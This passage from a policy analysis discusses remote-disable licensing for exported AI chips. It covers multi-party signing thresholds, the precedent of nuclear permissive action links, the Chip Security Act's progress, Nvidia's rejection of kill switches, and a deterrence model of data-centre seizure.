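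The chipmaker would see only license requests and attestation reports, which look much the same whoever is running the campus, so it would have to learn of a seizure from the operator, a government or the news. In his 2024 paper, Petrie argued that chipmakers probably shouldn't make license decisions because they have a conflict of interest. Refusing a license could bring a chipmaker bad publicity and scare off other buyers. Petrie would have a regulator approve and sign the licenses, and let chipmakers distribute them from their existing servers. Nvidia may not want to distribute them either, since it argues that a built-in switch endangers all users.

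A host country might prefer that the keys be held by a company that hopes to sell it more chips. But the US government has legal authority over Nvidia and could order it to stop signing licenses, so the host would get little protection from a political decision. With firmware licensing, the chipmaker would have some power even if it never signed a license, because it could sign firmware that didn't require one. Any agreement about who authorizes the chips would therefore have to bind the chipmaker too.

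The exporting government has diplomats, satellites and intelligence services, so it is best able to tell a coup from a riot. It also has many other interests in the host country, such as an air base, oil supplies or citizens in local prisons, and the host could use any of these to press for more licenses. The exporting government could also withhold licenses to win a dispute over tariffs. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one party to have so much leverage. A host might accept it anyway if it had no other way to get the chips.

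Under a shared arrangement, no single government could use the licenses to coerce a host, which should make the host more willing to agree. But members would have to share intelligence they might prefer to keep secret, and they would decide more slowly. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

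### How many parties must sign

Suppose the exporting government, an allied government and an international body each have a private key, and a chip accepts a license only if two of the three have signed it. No party can issue a license alone, or block one that the other two are willing to sign. Any two can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

More generally, if a license needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. Raising *k* makes a wrongful shutdown more likely but reduces the chance that the group will fail to act after a seizure.

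The table illustrates the size of this effect with invented figures, on the assumption that the parties decide independently. Each party has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign during a diplomatic quarrel, and a 20% chance of continuing to sign during a real seizure because of threats, bribes or indecision.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance of wrongful shutdown in a quarrel | Chance that seized chips keep getting licenses |
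|---|---|---|---|
| Single authorizer | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14% | 0.8% |

Requiring two of three authorizers to agree does better on both measures than relying on one, because no single mistaken or frightened party can decide the outcome alone. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since allies share intelligence and often make the same mistakes.

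A host might ask for one of the three keys. Under a two-of-three rule, it would sign its own licenses after a seizure and need only one more signature. On the same assumptions, this would raise the chance that the chips kept getting licenses from 10% to 36%. If all three had to sign, holding a key would not help the host, because either of the other parties could still stop the chips by refusing to sign.

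*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements between major states, describes a very lenient option in which a license from any one of several states would be enough to keep chips running. Disabling anyone's chips would therefore require all of those states to agree. This would reassure a host country that has a friendly state among the licensors, but that state could also keep a seized data center campus running.

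The same work recommends a stricter rule for updates to the chips' firmware. All the parties would have to sign a new version, but a majority could extend the life of the current one, so that no single state could disable the chips, or threaten to, by refusing to sign. Otherwise a state could, for example, secretly free its own chips from the mechanism and then disable everyone else's. The parties licensing a campus could similarly require two signatures for a routine renewal and three for a change in the terms.

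Members of a group would also want to know what the others had signed, because two of them could tell the third that they had stopped licensing the campus and then secretly continue. A signature proves that someone signed, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving nobody signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. One idea in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is to keep each key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign conflicting updates, though the details still need research.

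### When the authorizer fails

The threshold also determines how many keys a thief would need to license the campus and how many a saboteur would have to destroy to shut it down. Under a two-of-three rule, both numbers are two. If all three parties must sign, the thief needs three keys, but the saboteur has to destroy only one.

Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. This is a particular danger with security blocks, because nobody can replace their built-in public keys, whereas with firmware licensing, honest operators could install an update containing a new public key.

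Petrie's remedy is to keep encrypted backups of the keys in several distant places, with strict control over who can enter. He would store the keys in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign with a key without revealing it. But each backup gives a thief another target. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from either a theft or a loss.

A broken communication channel has the same effect as a refusal. Week-long licenses normally leave time to send requests by satellite or courier. But if the operator staggered its renewals across the week, a seventh of the licenses would expire within a day of the break. Renewing each license a few days early would prevent this, though it would also give a host state a few more days of computing after a seizure. If a group held the keys, it would need a rule for members who can't be reached, and Ansari lists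 this as an open problem. Under a two-of-three rule, the campus could keep running with one member out of reach, but would shut down if two were.

An authorizer might also refuse a license for political advantage or by mistake, perhaps because it believed a rumor during a failed coup. Such a refusal can be reversed because the chips restart when a new license arrives. At $5.5 million a day, a wrongful week-long shutdown would waste about $38 million of the chips' working life. Continuing to license a seized campus would leave the host state with chips that cost $6 billion, more than 150 times as much. On those figures alone, an authorizer should stop signing licenses if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that a seizure has happened.

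The figures leave out the harm to customers who would lose service and the sales lost if other countries stopped buying American chips, which they might do after seeing a campus shut down over a trade dispute. Those losses could be much larger than $38 million, so an authorizer has good reason to look for better evidence before it lets the licenses expire.

### The locks on American nuclear weapons

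The closest precedent for controlling equipment on another country's soil dates from the Cold War, when the United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries and fitted them with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the locks were originally meant to stop allies from using the weapons without authorization.

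The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. An attached memo from Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible aims in order of difficulty:

- Stop a psychotic individual from using a weapon.
- Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
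- Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat.
- Make sure a weapon would be useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner wrote that the last aim could not be fully achieved without further development to make the weapons destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. Designers of enclosures for AI chips have also considered self-destruction as a defense against tampering.

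He also considered who should hold the codes. Any level of command could hold them, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, and different weapons could have different codes. If a distant headquarters held them, the weapons would be unusable whenever its message failed to arrive. Similarly, a license key held in Washington is out of reach of soldiers who seize the campus, but it depends on a working channel. Keeping the key on the campus removes that dependence but lets the soldiers take it.

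The locks also made it easier to send weapons abroad. Kennedy had stopped supplying weapons to NATO allies in Europe until plans for installing the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Bellovin says American generals opposed the locks at first. The generals later accepted the locks because they could then place weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Petrie proposes a similar bargain for chipmakers, who would accept the mechanism in return for wider sales.

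Wiesner's memo estimated that the full program of locks would be finished in August 1964, but Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974. Early locks could also be bypassed, though with difficulty. By 1974, missiles based in the United States had a control system too, but the people in charge of the launch code had made the lock almost worthless by setting the code to 00000000. An authorizer could likewise make a chip's license lock almost worthless by letting a computer approve every license request, with nobody ready to stop it.

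The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A nuclear weapon should stay locked almost all the time, so withholding the code normally disrupts nothing. AI chips are meant to run day and night, and each missing license stops useful work. The United States also had its own custodians beside the weapons, whereas a chip exporter would usually have no guards at the data center, and a local company might own the chips. The allies relied on the United States for their defense, which gave them a strong reason not to take its weapons. A country that hosts a data center may not depend on the exporter in that way.

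### What a host would have to agree to

Countries that hosted American nuclear weapons wanted a say in their use. Italy sought "Control in the Use" of any on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. Britain's military chiefs took a similar view in 1950, when the US Air Force was delivering bomb casings to British bases but keeping the nuclear capsules in the United States. According to another account from the National Security Archive, the British and American governments later reached written understandings and reaffirmed them whenever either country changed leader, though Washington preferred loose terms.

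An authorizer of chip licenses would probably prefer loose terms, which would leave it free to judge each case, while a host spending billions of dollars on a campus would want precise ones. No exporter and host have published such an agreement for AI chips, so its terms are conjecture.

Seizure would be the hardest term to define. Armed entry clearly qualifies, and the agreement could also list events such as the forced transfer of the operator's shares, the appointment of a state administrator, or the loss of the operator's access for more than three days. A host would want to exclude police searches, tax audits and court orders that the operator could appeal. It might also want to exclude nationalization with fair compensation, but paying the owner would not satisfy an exporter worried about who controls the computing power. With a precise list, the exporter would also risk the host state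 taking control through steps that each fell just short of the definition.

The parties would also need to agree on who can act for the host. After a coup, the deposed president might ask the authorizer to stop the chips while the new government promised to honor every contract. The agreement could require the authorizer to base its decision on the operator's status on the campus, regardless of which government the authorizer recognized.

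Before stopping the chips, the authorizer could send the host a notice stating what had happened and what the host must do to put it right, and stop issuing new licenses that day. The licenses already on the chips would serve as a grace period, and if the dispute ended in time, new ones could arrive before any chip stopped. With the basic cycle-counting design, the host could switch the chips off after the notice and save any licenses the chips hadn't started using. Chips that need a new license at every start-up would prevent this.

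If the host insisted on a grace period longer than the license window, the authorizer would have to issue short licenses to cover the gap. Each extra day would give the campus another 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The authorizer could instead slow the chips in stages. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits for this, partly because a full shutdown also stops harmless work.

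The parties would have to appoint a review panel before any dispute, since they couldn't choose its members in the few days before the licenses ran out. The agreement would also need to specify whether the chips stop or the licenses keep renewing if the panel is late or divided. Stopping the chips puts the risk of delay on the host, while renewing the licenses lets a host state that has seized the campus benefit from every procedural objection it can raise.

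The agreement should also specify who pays for a wrongful shutdown. The operator would want protection from customer lawsuits over a decision it hadn't made. For AI agents, Chandra and colleagues similarly propose capping the liability of a company that stays within the limits of its license.

Hospitals and public services would need separate treatment, because stopping their chips could endanger people who had nothing to do with the seizure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a fallback that would let chips without a license keep doing some work. They might run in clusters too small to be dangerous, or run only programs that an authority had signed as safe, such as a particular model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model after the licenses expired.

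Both exceptions would be risky on a seized campus. Whoever seized it could divide its 100,000 chips into 12,500 clusters of eight, each able to run many existing models. No one could revoke permission for an approved program, even if someone later found a dangerous use for it, and the chipmaker couldn't reliably fix a flaw in the fallback rules. Basic security blocks couldn't make these distinctions, and Petrie leaves licenses for particular models to future work.

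A simpler solution would be to keep essential services off the campus, or to give them a backup elsewhere that doesn't need licenses. If they had to stay, the agreement could designate a few hundred chips for them and license those chips separately for longer periods. It should fix the number in advance, because a government planning a seizure could otherwise move more public services onto the campus to make a shutdown harder to justify.

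## Nvidia's refusal, China's questions and US legislation

No exporter and host country have published terms like these. Public debate is still about whether exported chips should have an off-switch. It began in May 2025 with a US bill against smuggling. Within three months, China's internet regulator had asked Nvidia whether anyone could shut down its chips from abroad, and Nvidia had replied that nobody could and that nobody should ever be able to.

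### A bill about smuggled chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act that month, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version. The bills were meant mainly to help find smuggled chips. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require location checks on exported advanced chips, and exporters would have had to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

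The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, also suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

A later stage of the bill came closer to an off-switch. Commerce would study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips worked, and would have to require any it found appropriate. A critical analysis, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, interpreted this as either slowing chips down or fitting them with a kill switch. Washington would also regard chips as illicitly acquired if a government seized the campus that held them, so this stage might eventually have produced a mechanism usable against a seizure.

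The drafters soon disclaimed any such intention in a revision dated July 15, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). It includes a clause under which the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a region lock). The revision also gave Commerce a year to introduce the location checks.

### China's regulator summons Nvidia

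On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within US export limits for China. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and agreed in mid-July to let them resume.

In its notice, the regulator said it was suspicious because American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents.

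The first claim was accurate, since the Chip Security Act was before Congress. The second went beyond the published research. Aarne and colleagues had found components for an off-switch in leading chips, such as secure boot, but nobody had publicly combined them into one. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had such a feature.

Nvidia would have found it hard to prove that the H20 had no backdoor. It would have had to show inspectors the chip's complete circuit design and firmware, then prove that the chips in Chinese data centers matched. Even that proof would have held only until the next firmware update, because Nvidia signs the firmware and could add a new function to any chip whose owner installed the update. The US government can give Nvidia orders, so Chinese customers had some reason to worry about updates even without evidence of an existing backdoor.

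Beijing objected to tracking as well as to remote shutdown. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features to its chips, according to Vietnam Star. Washington regarded a location check as a modest anti-smuggling measure, but it was therefore unwelcome in China even if it could not disable a chip.

### Nvidia's post and Beijing's advice to buyers

On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On August 5 it published a longer response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which mentions neither China nor the Chip Security Act. The response says that "some pundits and policymakers" want controls that can disable Nvidia's processors "without user knowledge and consent", and that some people suspect such controls already exist. Nvidia says its chips do not have them and should not.

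The post did not satisfy Beijing. On August 12, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national-security work. Reuters reported the same day that officials had asked large internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to explain why they were buying it, but had not ordered them to stop. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

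Beijing also discouraged these purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning was a convenient way to press them. It's therefore unclear how far officials believed their own allegation. But they could make it by citing only a bill and some research papers, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose even discussion of off-switches.

### A hidden command and a disclosed license

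The post describes a hidden control that someone abroad could trigger at any time. An offline license would differ because the buyer would know about it before signing, and nobody would send the chip a command.

Nvidia's main argument is that built-in controls create a single point of failure, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a serious objection to remote shutdown commands, because anyone who obtained the key for signing them could halt every online chip without warning.

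Nvidia compares the idea to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American dealers fit cars sold on credit with a similar device, which prevents the engine from starting if the buyer misses payments. Wired reported in 2010 that a former employee of a Texas dealership had misused such a system to disable the cars of more than 100 customers, who had agreed to the device when they bought them.

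Someone who stole the license-signing key could sign extra licenses, which would keep chips running but could not shut any down. To shut down honest customers' chips, an attacker would have to prevent the authorizer from issuing licenses until the existing ones expired. With weekly licenses, the authorizer would normally have several days to repair its systems or send licenses by another route.

That delay reduces the danger but does not remove it. If the authorizer were out of action for longer than the license window, every chip that depended on it would stop, even if nobody intended it. To address this, Petrie proposes keeping backup keys and involving several independent signers. Both would make a failure less likely, but customers would still depend on an outside organization to keep their machines working.

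In the post, Nvidia recommends "defense in depth", or layering safeguards so that no single weakness can compromise or shut down a system. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are also layered, but their purpose is to prevent unlocking. For a customer worried about wrongful shutdown, each added block is another circuit that could fail and spoil the chip's results. Protecting a chip against the host state can therefore conflict with keeping it reliable for everyone else.

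Nvidia's customers already depend on the company to keep its firmware-signing key secret, however. Someone who stole the key could sign firmware that damaged or disabled chips, although customers would still have to install it. An off-switch would add to that risk, and a remote command would add more risk than an expiring license would.

The post begins by listing equipment that uses Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles. The list is a good argument against putting an off-switch in every product, but a weaker one against the proposals for AI accelerators, since an exporter could confine the mechanism to chips sold for data centers. That would exempt most of the listed equipment, but a hospital that ran its diagnostic software on licensed data-center chips would still be exposed.

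Nvidia also objects that a hardwired switch is a permanent flaw. Security blocks would be permanent because their public keys and logic are part of the silicon, but the chipmaker could remove firmware licensing by signing a later version without it. This makes firmware licensing easier to correct, but also easier for anyone who can steal or coerce a signature to remove.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a historical lesson. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal permission listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators could use to identify the chip and request the two halves.

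The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try false blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then make encrypted calls that investigators could not decrypt.

Nvidia says researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip that malicious parties could exploit. But Blaze's attack mainly threatened the government's control, because it let users keep the encryption while escaping surveillance. The nearest equivalent for AI chips would be a host state running seized accelerators without licenses. His result is therefore stronger evidence that an off-switch might not work than that it would put customers at risk.

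The Clipper chip endangered its users because anyone who stole both halves of a key could listen to calls. An authorizer's key can permit a chip to compute, but it can't decrypt the data on the chip. Petrie acknowledges the remaining worry, that license requests might leak data.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is stronger on commercial grounds. Washington announced the chip and explained its purpose, but few people bought it. Disclosure would answer Nvidia's complaint about secrecy, but buyers might still prefer a competitor's chip that had no license. Much would depend on whether a competitor could supply enough of them.

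### Whose phone is it?

Some supporters compare an off-switch with the features that let people find or erase a stolen phone. Nvidia rejects the comparison because those features are optional software under the user's control.

On the example campus, the user is an American cloud company, and the soldiers are like the phone thief. If only the company could stop the licenses, the arrangement would look much like a locked phone, and Nvidia's objection would be weak. Nvidia's distinction would hold if Washington could stop them against the company's wishes, because a third party would then control the machine. It would hold even more clearly if the host government had bought the chips itself, since the off-switch would then work against the customer.

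Optional software would also be of little use in a seizure, because the host state could remove it from the servers or leave it turned off. Only a control that the chip's possessor cannot switch off would survive, and that is the kind Nvidia objects to. An operator could agree to such a control when buying the chips, but if the operator could cancel it later, so could whoever seized them.

Nvidia therefore has a strong case against a secret remote command. Its remaining objections to a disclosed license are the fear of outages and lost sales, and the buyer's loss of control over expensive equipment. An exporter and an operator could weigh these drawbacks against the risk of a campus being seized, a risk that Nvidia's post does not consider.

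### What the House text would require

Supporters of the Chip Security Act could answer Nvidia more simply, because their bill no longer pointed toward an off-switch. In March 2026 FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls on technology for China, urged members of Congress to vote for the bill. It argued that China had repeatedly obtained advanced American chips through smuggling, and noted that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

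*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed on June 28, would add a new version to the House's annual defense bill. The new version includes rules of construction, which guide how officials and courts read the rest of the text. Under the first, nothing in the text directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under another, the text does not require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

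The first rule is weaker than a ban. It establishes that Congress is not ordering an off-switch, but a later rule preserves Commerce's existing powers under export control law. A future Commerce Secretary might still try to make an off-switch a condition of particular exports. A chipmaker that challenged the condition would probably cite the first rule as evidence of what Congress wanted.

What the amendment does require is a reliable way to verify whether exported data center chips have gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country the Secretary names. The method need not involve the chip itself. The amendment lists three:

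- Inspectors could make periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could periodically attest that all the chips are accounted for. An American company would have to show that it kept continuous and secure control of them.
- The chips could exchange timed signals with a trusted landmark server.

Commerce could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. The March version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June version requires it only as far as Commerce's own report recommends. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might know when to expect one. The final column below assumes that the June text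 becomes law on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues a final rule and starts requiring mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of enhanced mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
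| Commerce decides whether to require the enhanced mechanisms | 2 years after that study | December 2030 |

Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if existing powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand.

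The study of enhanced mechanisms could help people designing off-switches, even though the law would not require them. Commerce would have to examine ways to stop tampering and unauthorized use, and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. Nobody has published such an estimate for any off-switch design. The original bill also listed ways to modify illicitly acquired chips as a subject to study, but the July 2025 revision appears to have deleted that item, and it is not in the June text.

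### How the text would apply to a seized campus

An American cloud company running 100,000 chips abroad could probably comply by attesting that it controlled them and could account for each one. If Commerce accepted that, the Act would not require adding anything to the chips. The company could no longer make that attestation once soldiers seized them.

Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that chips had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. After an open seizure, officials would learn little from such a report that the operator had not already told them. The chips might not count as diverted to a destination of concern, since they would still be in the country that Washington had approved. The Secretary could add that country to the list of such destinations, but that would not affect the chips themselves.

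US export rules treat a change of user within one country as a transfer that can require permission. Washington could therefore call the seizure an export violation and penalize companies that helped the host state. That would add to its legal grounds for punishment afterward, but it would not stop the host state from using the chips.

The amendment might still help in the months before a seizure. Commerce could keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it, and regular audits might reveal that chips were missing or that a local partner had opened some. If a later rule gave the chips licenses, an authorizer with a good record would also know which ones to stop licensing.

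### Into the annual defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so sponsors often try to attach measures that might not pass alone. By July 15, 2026, Senate negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the Senate's version of the bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). The package would also contain the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

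Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported two days later in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures, which seems to have removed the last important obstacle. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's description of this as a significant endorsement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last the sponsors needed and cites a Bloomberg report that the combined bill could appear within days.

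As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the June amendment, including on kill switches. But Faisal's account of the bill describes location tracking or inventory monitoring and does not mention disabling anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said the government should tag every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to", which Washington would already know in the case of a seized campus.

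The MATCH Act may be closer to an off-switch. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, according to Faisal, so Washington could refuse and let the equipment deteriorate. Withholding service would not stop a campus of AI accelerators quickly, because the chips need little servicing.

### Nvidia accepts location checks

Nvidia has become more willing to help locate its chips. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service. This was consistent with its August post, which had endorsed software that customers run with their knowledge and consent. In May 2026 Nvidia said the service could show customers where their processors are, monitor the processors' condition, and check their integrity cryptographically. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the client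 software is open source.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives, though they never put anything in writing, had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's remarks and adds that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

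Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so the quotation alone is weak evidence. But Nvidia's later conduct supports what Foster said. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of products for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

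The change came as Nvidia faced closer scrutiny of its export compliance, after news reports about a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a technology executive whose former employer is under US investigation for smuggling chips into China. Huang was also about to testify before the Senate. At the hearing on December 3, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

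For some customers, a tool that Nvidia once offered as an option is now a condition of doing business. That weakens the argument that Nvidia supports only monitoring the customer has freely chosen. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a supplier with operations in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. Petrie proposed this kind of bargain for licensing, although reporting a location is a much smaller concession for a customer than accepting that its machines might stop working.

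Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data center processors, about as many as the example campus would hold. But the new rule would not cover that campus, because its operator is American. If the soldiers seized a foreign provider's site instead, they could remove the software or disconnect it. The chips would then disappear from Nvidia's records but keep working.

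Nvidia has not publicly made a similar move on disabling chips. The only sign of one is an unconfirmed report by posttoday that the company plans to develop remote shutdown. Adding a shutdown function would also differ from requiring customers to report where their chips are, because it would give Nvidia the power to stop the chips, and Washington could then order the company to use that power.

### What US export terms require

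The Commerce Department can already attach conditions to exports without the Chip Security Act, through the export licenses it issues for many advanced chips. These licenses permit shipment and are separate from the digital licenses that keep a chip running. A condition in an export license can require a company to protect its chips, but violating it leads to penalties and doesn't affect how the chips work.

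As of early December 2026, no published export license, Commerce rule or Gulf agreement appears to require a way to disable chips. The newest rule, issued in November, concerns remote access. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes it as closing a loophole that allowed Chinese companies to use advanced chips in other countries. According to Martin, companies need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Neither account mentions an off-switch.

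The terms for the Gulf are harder to check. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It said both would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the requirements in full. Individual export licenses are also usually confidential.

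A private agreement could therefore contain an undisclosed promise, perhaps that an American operator would cut off remote services in an emergency. A requirement for a working off-switch is less likely, because the chips would need a mechanism that nobody has publicly shown to exist, and Nvidia's repeated denials would have to be false.

The Commerce Department could openly negotiate for a disabling mechanism before approving the next large shipment to the Gulf. It would have to persuade Nvidia to build the mechanism and the buyer to accept it. The buyer would have seen how China responded to the mere suspicion of such a mechanism.

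## Whether an off-switch would deter a seizure

If Nvidia built an off-switch and a buyer accepted it, a seized campus would be much less useful to the host state. But the off-switch would deter a seizure only if it affected the state's decision before the seizure began.

### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the Cold War strategist Glenn Snyder compared deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. Denial in his time might mean stationing enough troops on a border to stop an invasion, and punishment usually meant nuclear retaliation. The punishments for seizing a campus would be sanctions and canceled chip deliveries.

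Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that a threat of punishment tends to be more severe but less believable than a threat to deny an aggressor its gains, because the state that carries out the punishment may suffer in return. An exporter might hesitate to bomb a data center campus, or even to sanction a country that supplies its oil. Letting licenses expire is a smaller step, so a host state has more reason to expect the exporter to take it.

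Denial also remains useful if deterrence fails. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, give the example of India, which stationed troops in difficult terrain along its Himalayan border with China. Chinese forces attacked anyway in September 1967, but they couldn't advance and withdrew. Similarly, if a host state seized the chips despite the off-switch, the chips would still stop working, provided that the mechanism held. Unlike the Indian troops, an off-switch would not slow the attackers, but only reduce what their government gained.

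### What the host state has to believe

An off-switch can deter a seizure only if the host state knows that the chips have one, believes that it works, and believes that the authorizer would stop signing licenses. The host state must also want the chips for computing, because an off-switch would deprive it of little else.

An exporter could fairly easily show that the mechanism exists, for example by letting the licenses on a few chips expire while the host's engineers watched. Zilincik and Sweijs point out that a state can display its means of denial in exercises and demonstrations, whereas a willingness to punish is harder to convey.

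Proving that nobody can unlock the chips afterwards is much harder. The exporter could give the engineers some samples to try to unlock, but a failure would show only that those engineers couldn't do it in the time they had, and they might not admit it if they succeeded.

An off-switch would not deter a host state that had found a way around it. That state would have good reason to keep the discovery secret until it was ready to seize the chips, so the exporter would go on thinking that the deterrent worked.

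According to Yamashita, an attacker can usually estimate the effects of denial fairly easily because a lot of official information is available. But nobody has published the cost of defeating any off-switch for AI chips, so a host state would have to guess, and leaders who feel they must act tend to guess optimistically.

### What a seizure would be worth

A state facing a deterrent compares the expected value of defying it with the expected value of complying, as Schaub (2009) describes the decision. Punishment raises the costs of defiance, and denial lowers its benefits. For a host state thinking of seizing a campus, a simple version of the calculation is:

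expected gain = V × (w/T + p × f × r) − K

- V is the value of using the chips without restriction for the rest of their life.
- w is the license window and T is the chips' remaining life, so w/T is the share of that life covered by licenses already on the chips.
- p is the chance that the state finds a way around the off-switch.
- f is the share of the chips that it then unlocks.
- r is the share of their value left by that time.
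- K is everything the seizure costs the state, including sanctions, lost deliveries, laboratory work, and the taxes and computing services it would have received by leaving the campus alone.

Suppose V is $4 billion, two-thirds of what xAI reportedly raised to buy the same number of chips new. The license window is 30 days and the chips have four years left. If the off-switch is strong, the state might have a 30% chance of breaking it, unlock half the chips, and find that they had kept half their value. Before costs, the seizure would be worth:

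$4 billion × (30/1,461 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ $380 million

If the off-switch is weak, the state might have a 90% chance of breaking it, unlock 90% of the chips and keep 80% of their value. The same calculation gives about $2.7 billion. All these inputs and the costs in the table are invented. For simplicity, the costs are the same in every row.

| Protection | Value before costs | Gain if K is $300 million | Gain if K is $1 billion | Gain if K is $3 billion |
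|---|---|---|---|---|
| No off-switch | $4 billion | $3.7 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Weak off-switch | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Strong off-switch | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$2.6 billion |

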